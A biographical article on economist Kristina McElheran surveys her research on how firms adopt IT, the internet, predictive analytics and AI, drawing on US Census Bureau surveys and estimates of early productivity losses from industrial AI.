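# Kristina McElheran: economist of digital technology adoption at the University of Toronto

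## Training, Harvard and the first studies of technology in firms (to 2014)

Kristina McElheran is an economist who studies how firms adopt digital technology and how the firms perform and their workers fare afterwards. She is an associate professor of strategic management at the University of Toronto. She is best known for survey questions that she designed with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and researchers at the US Census Bureau. The questions produced some of the most representative figures on AI use by American firms. Her early research was on the business software and commercial internet of the late 1990s.

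McElheran came to economics indirectly. Her curriculum vitae (McElheran 2023) lists three years of political philosophy and French at Albion College, then two Stanford degrees: a bachelor's in political science (1993) and a master's in international development policy (1994). From 1994 to 1998 she worked in Menlo Park at Risk Management Solutions, then an early-stage startup, which made software for insurers exposed to natural disasters. She tested the software and ran early versions on clients' portfolios. After a diploma in economics from the London School of Economics in 1999, she joined Exemplary Software, a Cupertino startup developing web-based supply chain software, where she built the first quality-assurance team and helped pitch to investors. That second job was close to her later research, much of which is about firms doing business with each other over the web and why so many of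 them hesitated to do so.

She left Exemplary in 2002 for a doctorate in managerial economics and strategy at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. She completed it in 2009 with a dissertation on market position, organizational structure and investment in information technology (IT). A Census Bureau fellowship supported the work in 2007 and 2008. She also gained sworn access to the Bureau's confidential records on individual plants, and nearly all the research described below depends on them.

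Harvard Business School hired McElheran as an assistant professor in its technology and operations management unit. Sources differ on the dates. She gives 2008 to 2014 in her vitae. The University of Toronto's *Kristina McElheran* page lists the post as 2009 to 2013, but its text gives six years. In *Only as Strong as the Weakest Link*, McElheran (2017) counted five years at Harvard and one as a visiting scholar at MIT. She moved to Toronto in 2014.

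### The same technology, different results

McElheran studies why one manufacturer installs a piece of software and prospers, another gains nothing from it, and a third never buys it, even though all three can get it at the same price. Her Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile, *Kristina McElheran*, describes the puzzle as why transformative technologies so often disappoint, and for whom they eventually succeed. She put it more concretely in a 2016 magazine article, O'Reilly's *Taking a Value-Chain Perspective on Innovation*, noting that large firms do not always adopt new technology first, even though they have scale, experience and sometimes their own technical staff.

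Four terms from economics recur in this work.

*Adoption* is a firm's or plant's actual use of a technology, not inventing it or hiring people who know about it. Much depends on what the researcher counts as use. In a draft of *The Effect of Market Leadership in Business Process Innovation*, her study of online business, McElheran (2010) counted a plant as selling online only if it accepted orders over a computer network and the internet was its main network for doing so. This excluded plants that had a trial website but took most of their orders over an older private network.

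A *complement* raises the return to a technology when a firm uses the two together. Examples include skilled staff and enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that links a company's purchasing, production and accounts. In the same draft, plants with ERP were up to 4.9 percentage points more likely to buy supplies online, against an average of 21%. We would expect this if ERP and online buying are complements, but also if some managers simply like software.

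A *general-purpose technology* is one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further innovation. Forman and McElheran (2018), in *Firm Organization in the Digital Age*, used the steam engine and electrification as precedents. Both transformed production and work, but only after owners had relocated and reorganized production on a huge scale. If digital technology is similar, buying it is easier for firms than reorganizing to use it well.

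*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output after accounting for the labour, capital and other inputs used. If two plants have the same workers, machines and materials and one produces 10% more, its TFP is 10% higher. In her early work, McElheran used TFP mostly as a stand-in for things she could not observe, such as good management. Plants in the top fifth of their industry by TFP were slightly more likely to buy online, by 1.3 percentage points.

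### Who may buy the computers

In *Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms*, McElheran (2014) asked when companies with many plants choose each plant's IT at headquarters and when they leave the choice to the plant.

Both arrangements can go badly wrong. Her example of too little central control is Airbus, where two plants used incompatible versions of the same design software. The A380 airliner came two years late, and Airbus lost $6.1 billion in profits. The problems caused by too much central control are less visible. Headquarters picks a system that does not suit the local work, and the staff either rearrange the work around the software or go back to doing it by hand.

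She drew her predictions from team theory, a branch of economics that models people who share a goal but hold different information. In these models, a firm must trade off adapting to local conditions against coordinating across plants. It should delegate where a system fitted to local needs is very valuable, where local managers know things that are hard to communicate to headquarters, or where central managers have too much information to process. It should centralize where its plants most need to work together. Economists had built many such models but had very little evidence on whether firms behave that way, mainly because hardly anyone had large-scale data on who holds authority inside a company.

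McElheran used data from Harte Hanks, a commercial supplier, on which sites could make their own IT purchases. She matched its 1998 records for manufacturers to the Census of Manufactures, which left roughly 6,700 plants belonging to more than 3,000 firms. The match let her separate a plant's size from its importance to its parent firm, since a mid-sized plant can make up most of a small company or a tiny share of a large one.

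Most firms decentralized IT purchasing to some plants but not others. Plants were much more likely to have the authority to buy their own IT if they brought in a large share of the firm's sales, had local information advantages, or belonged to diversified firms. When coordination within the firm was more valuable, headquarters tended to decide, and these findings all fit team theory.

Larger firms were more centralized, although one would expect the reverse if overloaded headquarters delegate. An earlier Census Bureau working paper, *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms*, reported the same for firms with large IT budgets. McElheran concluded that agency costs, the losses a firm suffers when local managers pursue their own interests, probably matter too. She also noted that economies of scale from bulk buying might explain part of the pattern, though she treated them as outside the core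 theory.

These are correlations, with controls for factors such as the plant's age, mix of skills and industry. They describe how firms share out the decision, but don't show whether firms that follow the theory get more from their computers. That question is important because McElheran cited estimates that between 40% and 75% of large technology projects fail.

### Which firms went online

Her second sole-authored paper, *Do Market Leaders Lead in Business Process Innovation?* (McElheran, 2015), used the early internet to study whether dominant firms lead in changing how business is done. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter in the 1930s and 1940s have argued over whether dominant firms or small challengers drive technological change, but most of the research concerned new products. Dominant firms can spread the cost of an innovation over more sales, though they also have more to lose from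 disrupting a business that works.

The data came from a 1999 Census Bureau survey of how manufacturers used computer networks. The final study covered over 34,000 plants in 86 industries. According to estimates in the 2010 draft, 21% of American manufacturing plants bought over the internet, 15% sold over it, and only 6% did both.

In 1999, buying online and selling online were different activities for a firm. Firms mostly bought office supplies, lubricants and spare parts online. An industry analyst estimated that processing one such purchase cost $75 to $175 the old way and $10 to $15 in early online projects. To sell online, a firm had to move sales of its finished goods, and its dealings with distributors, onto a new system that the distributors also had to accept. The sales site that the toolmaker Milacron launched in January 1999 took ten months and more than 120 people, and the company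 spent as much on customization and consulting as on software licences.

In the draft, McElheran modelled a plant as adopting a practice when its net benefit from doing so is above zero:

Pr(plant adopts) = Pr(NB(MS, X) + ε > 0)

Here NB is the net benefit, MS is the plant's market share, X is other measured features such as size, age, skills and industry, and ε is everything unmeasured. She estimated the equations for buying and selling together because something unmeasured, such as a shared server, could push a plant towards both. She used market share from 1997, two years before the survey, to reduce the risk that going online had affected market share rather than the reverse.

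In her 2017 summary of the published results, McElheran compared plants in the top quarter by market share with the rest. The leaders were 20% more likely to buy online and 48% more likely to have adopted ERP, but 36% less likely to sell online. Installing ERP is notoriously disruptive inside a company, so reluctance to face internal upheaval is unlikely to explain why leaders held back from selling online. Online selling differs because customers also have to change how they work.

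Two further comparisons support that reading. The leaders' reluctance to sell online disappeared where customers were in technologically savvy areas. It was also weaker in markets with little competition, where a firm could more safely tell its customers to adapt. The second result is shakier, because in 2010 McElheran had looked for an effect of competition using profit margins and measures of industry concentration and found none.

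The link between market share and online selling remained when McElheran controlled for plants' use of Electronic Data Interchange, an expensive private system that predates the web. Big manufacturers might already have been selling electronically over it and so had less need of the internet, which could have explained the whole pattern. Plants with such a system were 38% less likely to sell online.

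Her explanation of the result changed between the 2010 draft and the published version. In the draft, and in a Census Bureau working paper also called *Do Market Leaders Lead in Business Process Innovation?*, she described online buying as an "incremental" innovation and online selling as a "radical" one. She had set out in advance two tests of what makes a process radical, its complexity and its strategic sensitivity, but then found that she needed a third, whether the process crosses the boundary of the firm. Because she added this test to fit the findings, the label "radical" does not explain much. The published version makes a narrower claim about the costs that fall on customers, which other researchers can check more easily.

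In one of the draft's robustness checks, McElheran merged buying and selling into a single category, "e-commerce", and the relationship with a plant's market share vanished because the two opposite effects cancelled out. If the survey had recorded only whether a plant used e-commerce, she would have concluded that market leadership made no difference.

The study covers only one year and measures adoption rather than success. McElheran suggested that smaller firms might overtake leaders whose customers lagged behind, which is a plausible inference from who was selling online in 1999. Only later data could show whether any of them did, or whether the leaders were right to wait.

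### The internet and the boundary of the firm

McElheran later returned to the same period with Chris Forman, an economist now at Cornell University. *The Digital Reorganization of Firm Boundaries* (Forman and McElheran, 2014), an earlier version of their study, covered about 2,500 plants and appeared while she was still listed at Harvard and MIT. The finished article, *Production Chain Organization in the Digital Age* (Forman and McElheran, 2025), covers more than 5,600 plants.

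The subject is vertical integration, meaning how many successive stages of production a firm carries out itself. A steel plant, for example, can send its output to a sister plant that makes car parts or sell it to an outside buyer. Cheaper communication should lead firms to sell more on the market if it mainly makes outsiders easier to deal with, but to keep more production inside if it mainly makes a large company easier to run.

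Forman and McElheran studied where plants shipped their goods, whereas most earlier studies had looked at what firms own. For each plant, they calculated the share of shipments that went to other plants of the same firm for further processing, and compared 1992, before the commercial internet, with 2002. Following the same plant over time removes any influence that stays fixed, such as its location. According to their 2018 draft, these internal transfers made up only 14% of output by value in 1992 and 12% in 2002. Many firms that owned plants at successive stages of production reported none.

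In the published version, Forman and McElheran found that using the internet to coordinate with outside partners brought a significant decline in vertical integration. In the draft, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in such use was associated with a fall of roughly 8% in the internal share, or about one percentage point from a starting share of 14%. IT for coordination inside the firm had no effect on the share in that draft. The response varied considerably between plants. Mangus-Sharpe (2024), in *Research*, a Cornell account of the study, reported that firms already selling both internally and externally seemed the most adaptable, and that plants short of capacity were among those that changed most.

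The internet may have caused the shift, or firms that were already starting to sell more to outsiders may have bought the technology to help them do it. To find out, the two economists used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a plant adopts the technology but should not otherwise affect where it sells. In the draft, one was an engineering estimate of the local cost of delivering telecommunications service. The others were based on the IT investments of related plants in the same firm and of their competitors. The first is more convincing, since a company that had decided to sell more to outsiders might well have bought IT for all its plants at once. The results suggested that the internet did cause the shift.

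Forman and McElheran also argued in the draft that their findings would matter even if they didn't strictly prove cause. If some third factor had led firms both to adopt the internet and to sell more outside, the study would still show how closely the two changes go together. Forman told Mangus-Sharpe that changes in firms' use of analytics have also come with changes in their organization, and he thinks the same is "very likely" happening with AI.

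## Census surveys of data use and AI, with Erik Brynjolfsson (2013 to 2024)

McElheran's early studies relied on questions other people had written, and she was lucky that the 1999 survey asked about online buying and selling separately. She dates her affiliation with MIT, where Brynjolfsson then taught, to 2013. Over the next decade, they helped the Census Bureau write new questions, first about how managers use data and then about AI.

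### Why the Census Bureau

Most research on AI in business had measured things other than its use, such as patents for AI inventions and job advertisements for people with AI skills. These measures can miss a medical clinic that buys dictation software, because it may neither invent AI nor advertise for such people. Researchers who asked firms directly often reached only large ones. *Strength in Numbers* (Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim, 2011) found that firms that based decisions on data had 5–6% higher output and productivity, but its sample was 179 large listed companies.

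In *AI Adoption in America* (2023), McElheran, Li and colleagues described the problem as getting the "denominator" right. More than three-quarters of American firms with employees have fewer than ten. Surveys by consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte oversample large companies and so report much higher AI use. The Census Bureau has records of nearly every employer in the country, and the law requires firms to answer some of its surveys.

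One of these is the Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS), which goes to manufacturing plants. McElheran was not involved at the start. According to Buffington, Hennessy and Ohlmacher (2018), in *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)*, the Bureau developed the first wave, for 2010, with Brynjolfsson and the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen. For its main manufacturing survey, the Bureau sends all of a company's forms to one address, usually headquarters, and an accountant often fills them in. It sent the MOPS form directly to about 50,000 plants, addressed to the "Plant Manager". That was a good decision, because about 40% of the variation in management practices turned out to be between plants of the same firm.

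McElheran joined the team for the 2015 wave, which had more questions on data. Plants now reported how often they relied on predictive analytics, who chose what data they collected, and how they organized production. In 2019 she and Brynjolfsson won $675,000 in grants from the Kauffman and Russell Sage foundations for the next wave, which covered 2021 and had separate questions on AI and predictive analytics. McElheran later used the answers to study AI in factories.

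The Annual Business Survey (ABS) covers firms across the private non-farm economy. The Census Bureau and the National Science Foundation's statistics centre launched it in 2018 by merging three older surveys. The only questions designed specifically for the first wave were about technology. They covered what information a firm kept in digital form, which cloud services it bought, and how far it used technologies such as robots and machine learning in production. Nikolas Zolas of the Census Bureau, McElheran and seven others reported the first results on all these topics in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (2020). Large firms were well ahead in adoption, and small older firms lagged.

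Other researchers use these surveys too. The Bureau publishes summary tables, and economists with approved projects can work on the confidential records. Bloom and colleagues, for instance, used the MOPS to link management practices to plants' productivity, survival and growth.

### Plants that run on data

Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2016), in *The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making*, used the first MOPS wave, which asked plants about 2010 and also asked them to recall 2005. Data-driven decision-making means that managers rely on collected data to make decisions. Brynjolfsson and McElheran counted a plant as data-driven only if its respondent rated both the availability and the use of data in the top two of five categories. The plant also had to track at least ten performance indicators, such as cost or waste, and set both short-term and long-term targets.

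Among roughly 18,000 plants with data for both years, the share above the threshold rose from 11% to 30%. It rose from 13% to 34% among plants in multi-plant firms and from 5% to 15% among single-plant firms. Adoption was also more common in plants with more college-educated workers and more IT, and in plants whose managers heard about new practices from many sources, such as consultants, suppliers and trade associations. Each additional source was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of adopting by 2010. Plants whose respondent had above-median tenure were 5.2 percentage points less likely to adopt. Experienced managers may feel less need for data, or they may answer the questions differently.

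The tripling depends on managers' memory of 2005, which may be poor. In the 2015 wave, only 19% of plants met a similar definition based on their recall of 2010, compared with 30% based on what plants reported at the time. The samples differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if managers tend to forget how much they already used data, adoption grew more slowly than the paper suggests.

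*Data in Action*, a companion paper by Brynjolfsson and McElheran, looked for benefits from data use in a similar sample. In an MIT brief summarizing the result, they reported that greater use of data was associated with at least 3% higher productivity on average, and that the gain appeared only after plants adopted the practice (Brynjolfsson and McElheran, 2017).

### Forecasting and what it needs

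Predictive analytics uses statistical or algorithmic models of past and current data to predict unknown events. In *The Power of Prediction* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin (then a researcher at MIT) and McElheran studied its use in more than 30,000 plants from the 2015 MOPS. The survey asked how often, from never to daily, a plant relied on statistical models to forecast things like demand or production. By this measure, 73% of plants used predictive analytics in 2010 and 80% did in 2015.

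In the same sector and year, 30% of plants were data-driven and 73% used predictive analytics. The threshold for predictive analytics was much lower, since one forecast a year was enough, and most plants used forecasts only yearly or monthly.

To estimate the effect on productivity, the three economists compared plants' sales after accounting for their inputs. In simplified form:

log(sales) = β₀ + β₁·PA + β₂·log(capital) + β₃·log(labour) + β₄·log(materials and energy) + other features + ε

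PA is 1 if the plant uses predictive analytics and 0 if it doesn't, so β₁ is roughly the percentage gap in sales between users and non-users with the same inputs. With only a few basic controls, the gap was 2.9%. Adding controls for IT, education, production design and management practices reduced it to 1.45%, so about half of the original gap came from users being better equipped and better run. For a typical plant with sales of $32 million, the two gaps equal about $918,000 and $464,000 in sales a year.

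Because productive plants might be more likely to buy analytics, the economists looked for something that pushed plants to adopt it for reasons unrelated to productivity, as in the study with Forman. They chose government rules on data collection, which affected about a quarter of plants. A paper mill that has to monitor its emissions needs sensors and trained staff, and may then also use them for forecasting. This method raised the estimated gain from each step up in frequency, such as yearly to monthly, from 0.9% to 5.1%.

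To explain this very big jump, the economists suggested that survey errors had pulled down the ordinary estimate, or that the rules had most helped plants that were bad at using data. Another possible explanation is that compulsory data collection makes plants more productive in ways unrelated to forecasting. The economists' own example could support either explanation. At the aluminium company Alcoa, a new chief executive's safety drive produced data on maintenance and working practices, and productivity improved.

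The timing is better evidence. Plants that adopted analytics between 2010 and 2015 performed no differently from non-adopters through 2013, but they were ahead by 2014 and had caught up with the early adopters by 2016. This makes it unlikely that high productivity came first and paid for the analytics. A new manager who introduced analytics along with other improvements could still produce the same pattern.

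The gains were concentrated in certain kinds of plants. Predictive analytics raised productivity by an estimated 4.1% in plants in the top tenth for IT capital, 2.9% in plants in the top quarter for college-educated staff, and 3.1% in plants with a continuous-flow or similar production process. Plants of this last type make large volumes of a few products with little variation, which gives them plenty of comparable data. In plants without the feature in question, the estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.75%, and none was statistically different from zero.

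Managers can buy computers and hire graduates, but fewer than 0.7% of plants a year switched to continuous-flow production, because switching means rebuilding the factory. If a workshop that makes custom parts gets weak returns from forecasting, bad management may have little to do with it. Even so, McElheran told the Rotman School of Management she found it "puzzling" that so many plants used analytics without the complements that make it worthwhile.

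McElheran and Jin also studied cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power instead of buying their own machines. They looked at, among other things, how it relates to the survival and performance of young plants. In November 2023, McElheran still listed their two main papers on cloud computing as unpublished.

### AI use in 2017

The first ABS went to 850,000 firms, and about 583,000 answered, a response rate of 69%. Comparable European surveys had response rates between 5% and 35%. *AI adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the 2023 working paper, uses the answers to measure AI use across the economy. The working paper gives the number of firms analysed as 474,000 in its introduction but 447,000 in its tables, probably because two digits were swapped. After weighting, the sample represents over 4 million firms.

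A firm counted as an AI user if it used at least one of five technologies in producing goods or services: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that move goods around a site). In 2017, 5.8% of firms met this definition, including 2.2% that used AI in more than a quarter of their production. Another 1.1% were only testing AI. Machine learning was the most common technology, used by 2.9% of firms, and guided vehicles were the least common, at 0.8%.

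Weighted by employment, the rate was 18.2%. The unweighted rate is the share of firms that use AI, and the weighted rate is the share of workers employed by those firms. Suppose 94 firms don't use AI and have 10 workers each, five use it and have 10 workers each, and one uses it and has 160. Then 6% of firms use AI, but they employ 210 of the 1,150 workers, or 18%. The weighted rate includes everyone on those firms' payrolls, including workers who don't use AI themselves.

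Most firms with more than 5,000 employees used some AI, partly because a bigger company has more places where someone might use it. If a company were made up of 100 small firms, each with an independent 5% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. McElheran and colleagues pointed out that, by this reasoning, large firms should have had even higher rates of AI use than they did.

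AI use was highest in manufacturing and information, at about 12% of firms each, while construction and retail had about 4%. Among narrower industries outside manufacturing, medical laboratories had the highest rate, at 23.7%, followed by doctors' offices at 19.0%. Most of them used voice recognition (19.9% of all laboratories and 15.9% of all doctors' offices). The survey's definition of AI included software that turns speech into text, so a doctor who dictated notes to a computer could count as an AI user.

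AI use was also correlated with the use of other technologies. Firms that bought cloud services were 5 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that didn't. Of the 1.3% of firms that used robots, 57.5% also used AI. Economists would expect this pattern from an emerging general-purpose technology, though McElheran and colleagues declined to say whether AI is one.

The survey also covered the owners, finance and strategy of about 75,000 startups, defined as firms no more than five years old. About 6% of these startups used AI, compared with 18.8% of those with venture capital. With the other measured features held constant, startups with venture capital were 8.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. Those that considered intellectual property very important were 6.1 points more likely, and those that had recently changed their processes were 5.4 points more likely.

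The findings on owners are weaker. According to the paper's abstract, AI-using startups had younger owners, but owners under 35 were no more common among them than among other startups (11.2% against 11.5%). Owners over 55 were slightly less common at AI-using startups, but the link with age disappeared in the full model, which explained only 23% of the variation in AI use.

Among large metropolitan areas, San Francisco had the highest share of single-site startups using AI, at 9.5%, followed by Nashville and San Antonio at 8.3%. When startups were weighted by employment, Riverside, California, ranked first at 20%, and San Antonio fell to 3.8%. Both rankings are sensitive to a few firms. The data cover about 30,000 startups in 49 areas, or around 600 per area, so a typical area has only a few dozen that use AI, and one large employer can move a city far up the weighted ranking.

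McElheran and colleagues warned of an "AI divide" if large firms and leading cities kept their early advantage. The evidence is much stronger for a divide between firms than between places. Among single-site startups, 4.1% used AI in the smallest areas and 5.9% in the largest. When weighted by employment, the rate was slightly higher in the smallest areas, at 8.2% compared with 7.7% in the largest.

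The study covers only 2017, so it can't show whether either gap would grow. It also leaves out firms that adopted AI and failed before 2018. AI users tended to grow faster, but the data can't show whether AI helped them grow or growing firms could better afford it. The data come from well before generative AI, which writes text and makes images, reached most businesses.

### From 6% to 69%

The Census Bureau publishes more recent figures every two weeks from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Fortune (2024) reported that 3.7% of firms in that survey used AI in autumn 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024. These figures are lower than the ABS figure for 2017, but AI use is unlikely to have fallen. The difference more likely arose because the ABS asked about each technology by name, so a firm could count as a user even if nobody there thought of its dictation software as AI.

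In November 2025, the Bureau changed the BTOS question from asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" to asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer whose marketing staff wrote emails with a chatbot could reasonably have answered no before the change and yes afterwards. The reported rate of AI use rose from around 9% in mid-2025 to about 18% at the end of the year. The new wording probably explains part of this rise, but use was already growing quickly. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, put the growth at 68% in the year to September, before the change.

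The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, including two of McElheran's co-authors, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The 2017 figure comparable to that 18% is 5.8%.

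In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found a far higher rate of AI use over the same winter. They surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of firms used AI. That figure is an average across the four countries, not a US rate.

| Survey | Period | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 2017 | Any of five technologies in production | 5.8% of firms (18.2% by employment) |
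| BTOS | Autumn 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% of firms |
| BTOS | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% of firms (32% by employment) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Nov 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% of individuals |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | Any current use, as reported by executives | 69% of firms, four-country average |

Yotzov and colleagues observed that recent estimates of AI adoption differ more than tenfold, which they attributed to sampling, question design and respondents' incentives. Firm size probably matters a lot, because most firms in the Census count are tiny and larger firms use AI more, so a survey with fewer tiny firms will find a higher rate. The choice of respondent may also matter, since more than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves and those who did would be unlikely to say that their firm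 didn't.

The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

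## AI in American factories: early losses and later growth (2021 to 2026)

McElheran and Brynjolfsson wrote two papers using responses to the AI questions in the 2021 MOPS, with Mu-Jeung Yang of the University of Colorado and Zachary Kroff, then at the Census Bureau. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) describes which plants used AI and what kept others from using it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) estimates how AI affected the plants' performance. It finds that AI made factories less productive at first, and that early users later grew faster than other firms.

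### Which plants used AI

The survey defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for an objective that is determined by humans". McElheran and colleagues added the quoted phrase because managers who tested the questions resisted the idea that a machine might choose its own goals.

Because managers can overlook the AI in their software, the survey had two sets of questions about AI. One covered six activities, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. The other named specific technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots.

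The answers came from about 28,500 plants, weighted to represent roughly 300,000. By the broadest measure, 22.8% of plants used AI in 2021. The rate was 12.6% for the kinds of technology that the ABS covered, close to the 12% of manufacturing firms that used AI in 2017. Plants and firms are different units, but much of the gap between 22.8% and 12% probably comes from asking about more kinds of technology. Most plants that used AI used little of it. On average across all plants, AI played a part in 8% of production by the broad measure and 2.3% by the narrow one.

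AI users tended to be large plants that already used predictive analytics and cloud computing. Plants' spending on their own computers did not predict AI use. Plants that closely tracked performance indicators and production targets used more AI, but those that tied pay and promotion to performance used less. A plant's earlier productivity did not predict AI use either, which McElheran and colleagues took as a sign that a lack of organizational readiness is a key barrier.

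When asked what had prevented or delayed AI use, 43% of managers named cost, 28% saw no use for it, 12% said the plant lacked AI expertise, and 9% mentioned employees' attitudes. Only 1% cited uncertainty about regulation.

### Why productivity might fall first

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the productivity J-curve in 2021, using data on public companies. As Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, firms that adopt a general-purpose technology divert resources to reorganizing and learning, which official statistics don't count as output. Suppose a plant takes 10 of its 100 workers off production to redesign how it works. The statistics still include all 100 workers but only the goods that 90 of them make, so measured productivity falls by about 10%. If the redesign succeeds, output later rises with no recorded investment to explain it.

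McElheran and colleagues argue that much of the early fall in factories is real, whereas that account treats it as largely a measurement problem. They give the example of an algorithm that adjusts the settings of a production line. The line starts with settings that work fairly well, and to find better ones the algorithm has to try others, many of them worse. The plant loses output while the algorithm learns. Other parts of the factory have to adjust too. Managers may keep an old line running as a backup, or buy robots for a step that can't keep up with the one AI has sped up.

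### Three estimates of the loss

McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. They estimated the effects of raising the index by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much values vary across a sample.

| Method | Who it describes | Effect of one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | About 28,500 plants in 2021 | TFP 1.3% lower |
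| Instrumental variable | The roughly 3% of plants whose adoption depended on expertise | TFP about 44% lower |
| Change within firms | About 55,000 firms, 2012 to 2017 | Value added about 2% lower |

In an ordinary regression that controlled only for other kinds of data analysis, plants with more AI had about 10% higher value added, which is the value of a plant's output minus the cost of the materials and energy it buys. The advantage disappeared when McElheran and colleagues controlled for size and industry, and it became a 1.3% loss when they also controlled for machinery and other physical capital. Plants that use AI own more equipment, so a researcher without data on equipment would attribute the machines' output to AI and could easily conclude that AI had raised value added.

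For the within-firm estimate, McElheran and colleagues assumed that almost no manufacturer used AI in 2012 and treated all AI use in 2017 as new. As in McElheran's study with Forman, comparing each firm with itself over time rules out fixed differences between firms as an explanation, but not changes during the period, such as a new chief executive.

McElheran and colleagues tried to deal with such hidden differences by using an instrumental variable, a method she had also used to study the internet and predictive analytics. The instrument was whether a manager did not name lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Most managers had been in their jobs for over five years, so firms had probably not hired them for AI skills. If so, a plant's AI expertise was partly luck and only weakly related to how well people ran the plant in other ways. They also controlled for management practices and the share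 of staff with degrees.

Plants that reported no lack of expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their value added was about 6% lower than that of similar plants. The method attributes the whole gap in value added to the gap in AI use, and divides one by the other. For labour productivity, in logarithms:

−0.0639 ÷ 0.0827 ≈ −0.77

For TFP, the same method gives −0.587. To turn this into a percentage:

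exp(−0.587) − 1 ≈ −0.44

The estimated loss is therefore 44%. The estimated fall in profits is about $11 million a year, as much as the average plant in the sample earned.

The 44% figure covers plants that used a lot of AI only because they had the expertise. It excludes committed adopters, who would have hired any experts they needed, and plants that would not have adopted AI either way. The plants it covers made up 3% of the sample. They were more likely than average to belong to a multi-plant firm and to spend heavily on cloud computing, but much less likely to store most of their information digitally or to share a site with headquarters. McElheran and colleagues suggest that these plants did so badly because they had too little data to train AI and too little support from the rest of the company.

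### Is the instrument valid?

The calculation multiplies a small gap between plants by about twelve, so it also multiplies any error in that gap. If plants that reported no lack of expertise were 1% less productive for a reason unrelated to AI, the method would show an apparent productivity loss from AI of about 11%.

McElheran and colleagues considered whether lacking AI expertise might simply be a sign of a badly run plant. If it were, plants that didn't report a lack should have been more productive, but they were less productive. This answers that objection well, but reporting a lack could instead be a sign of a well-run plant. A manager may have to look into AI seriously before discovering that the plant lacks the expertise, while one who has never thought about AI has no reason to mention it. If the managers who looked into AI also ran better plants, the other plants would be less productive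 for reasons unrelated to AI.

McElheran and colleagues tested for hidden differences of this kind in two groups where expertise had no detectable effect on AI use: job shops, which make small custom orders, and single-plant firms. Any productivity gap linked to the instrument in these groups should come from something other than AI. The gaps were 1% to 2%, and neither was statistically different from zero. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out hidden differences, since the 95% confidence intervals implied by the published standard errors also include the 6% gap found in the full sample.

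They also tried another instrument, a different answer to the same survey question, which said that AI was already in wide or increasing use at the plant. With this instrument, they found no statistically clear effect on productivity. They took this as evidence that the survey question had not created the loss. The result also suggests that committed users did not suffer losses close to 44%.

McElheran and colleagues compared the size of the estimate with the result of an experiment by Bloom and others in Indian factories, where better management raised TFP by about 60%. The experiment shows that organizational changes can have very large effects, but it isn't evidence that AI had one in American factories.

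McElheran and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims over time. In April 2025, they announced "causal evidence" of a J-curve in their abstract and put the loss at around 60 percentage points. By July, they had removed that phrase from the abstract and restated the loss as 44%. They were probably correcting the arithmetic, because −0.587 looks like a 59% loss if one reads the logarithm directly as a percentage. In the December text, they said they were not trying to produce definitive causal estimates, although their conclusion still says that AI adoption "robustly causes" short-run losses. They used the December abstract again for a conference in France in July 2026.

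The direction of the effect is more credible than its estimated size of 44%, because all three methods show a loss and their likely errors differ. Better-run plants usually adopt technology sooner, which would make AI look more useful than it is, so this bias can't explain the loss in the ordinary regression.

### Changes inside the plants

McElheran and colleagues then looked for direct signs of disruption using the same instrument. They estimated that one standard deviation more AI use added $2.9 million to the yearly change in a plant's stock of half-finished goods. Many American manufacturers follow "lean" methods, keeping this stock low to expose problems quickly, so a build-up suggests that production was no longer running smoothly. Plants with more AI also had more industrial robots and about 43% fewer workers. These figures apply to the same small group of plants and are only as reliable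 as the instrument.

Plants at least 25 years old accounted for most of the productivity losses. Their estimated loss of total factor productivity was 68%, while younger plants had no statistically clear loss. Older plants with more AI also had fewer structured management practices. Their non-managers were less likely to review performance indicators, and fewer of their workers knew the production targets.

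To explain why this might matter, McElheran and colleagues cited a study of an American car plant where assembly workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production. An old factory has built up a lot of knowledge through routines like this. If AI replaces the routines, or the workers who took part in them, the factory can lose that knowledge before the new system works well.

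The survey recorded these practices in 2021, so McElheran and colleagues inferred rather than observed that older plants had dropped them. Their estimate of how much of the loss this explains changed from about one-third in April 2025 to about half in July. In the December version, they calculated that weaker management alone would reduce TFP by 32% and compared this with the total loss of 68%. But percentage losses compound. A plant that loses 32% and then 53% of what remains has lost 68% in all, so management would account for the smaller part. Comparing logarithms accounts for this compounding and gives about 35%, close to the original one-third.

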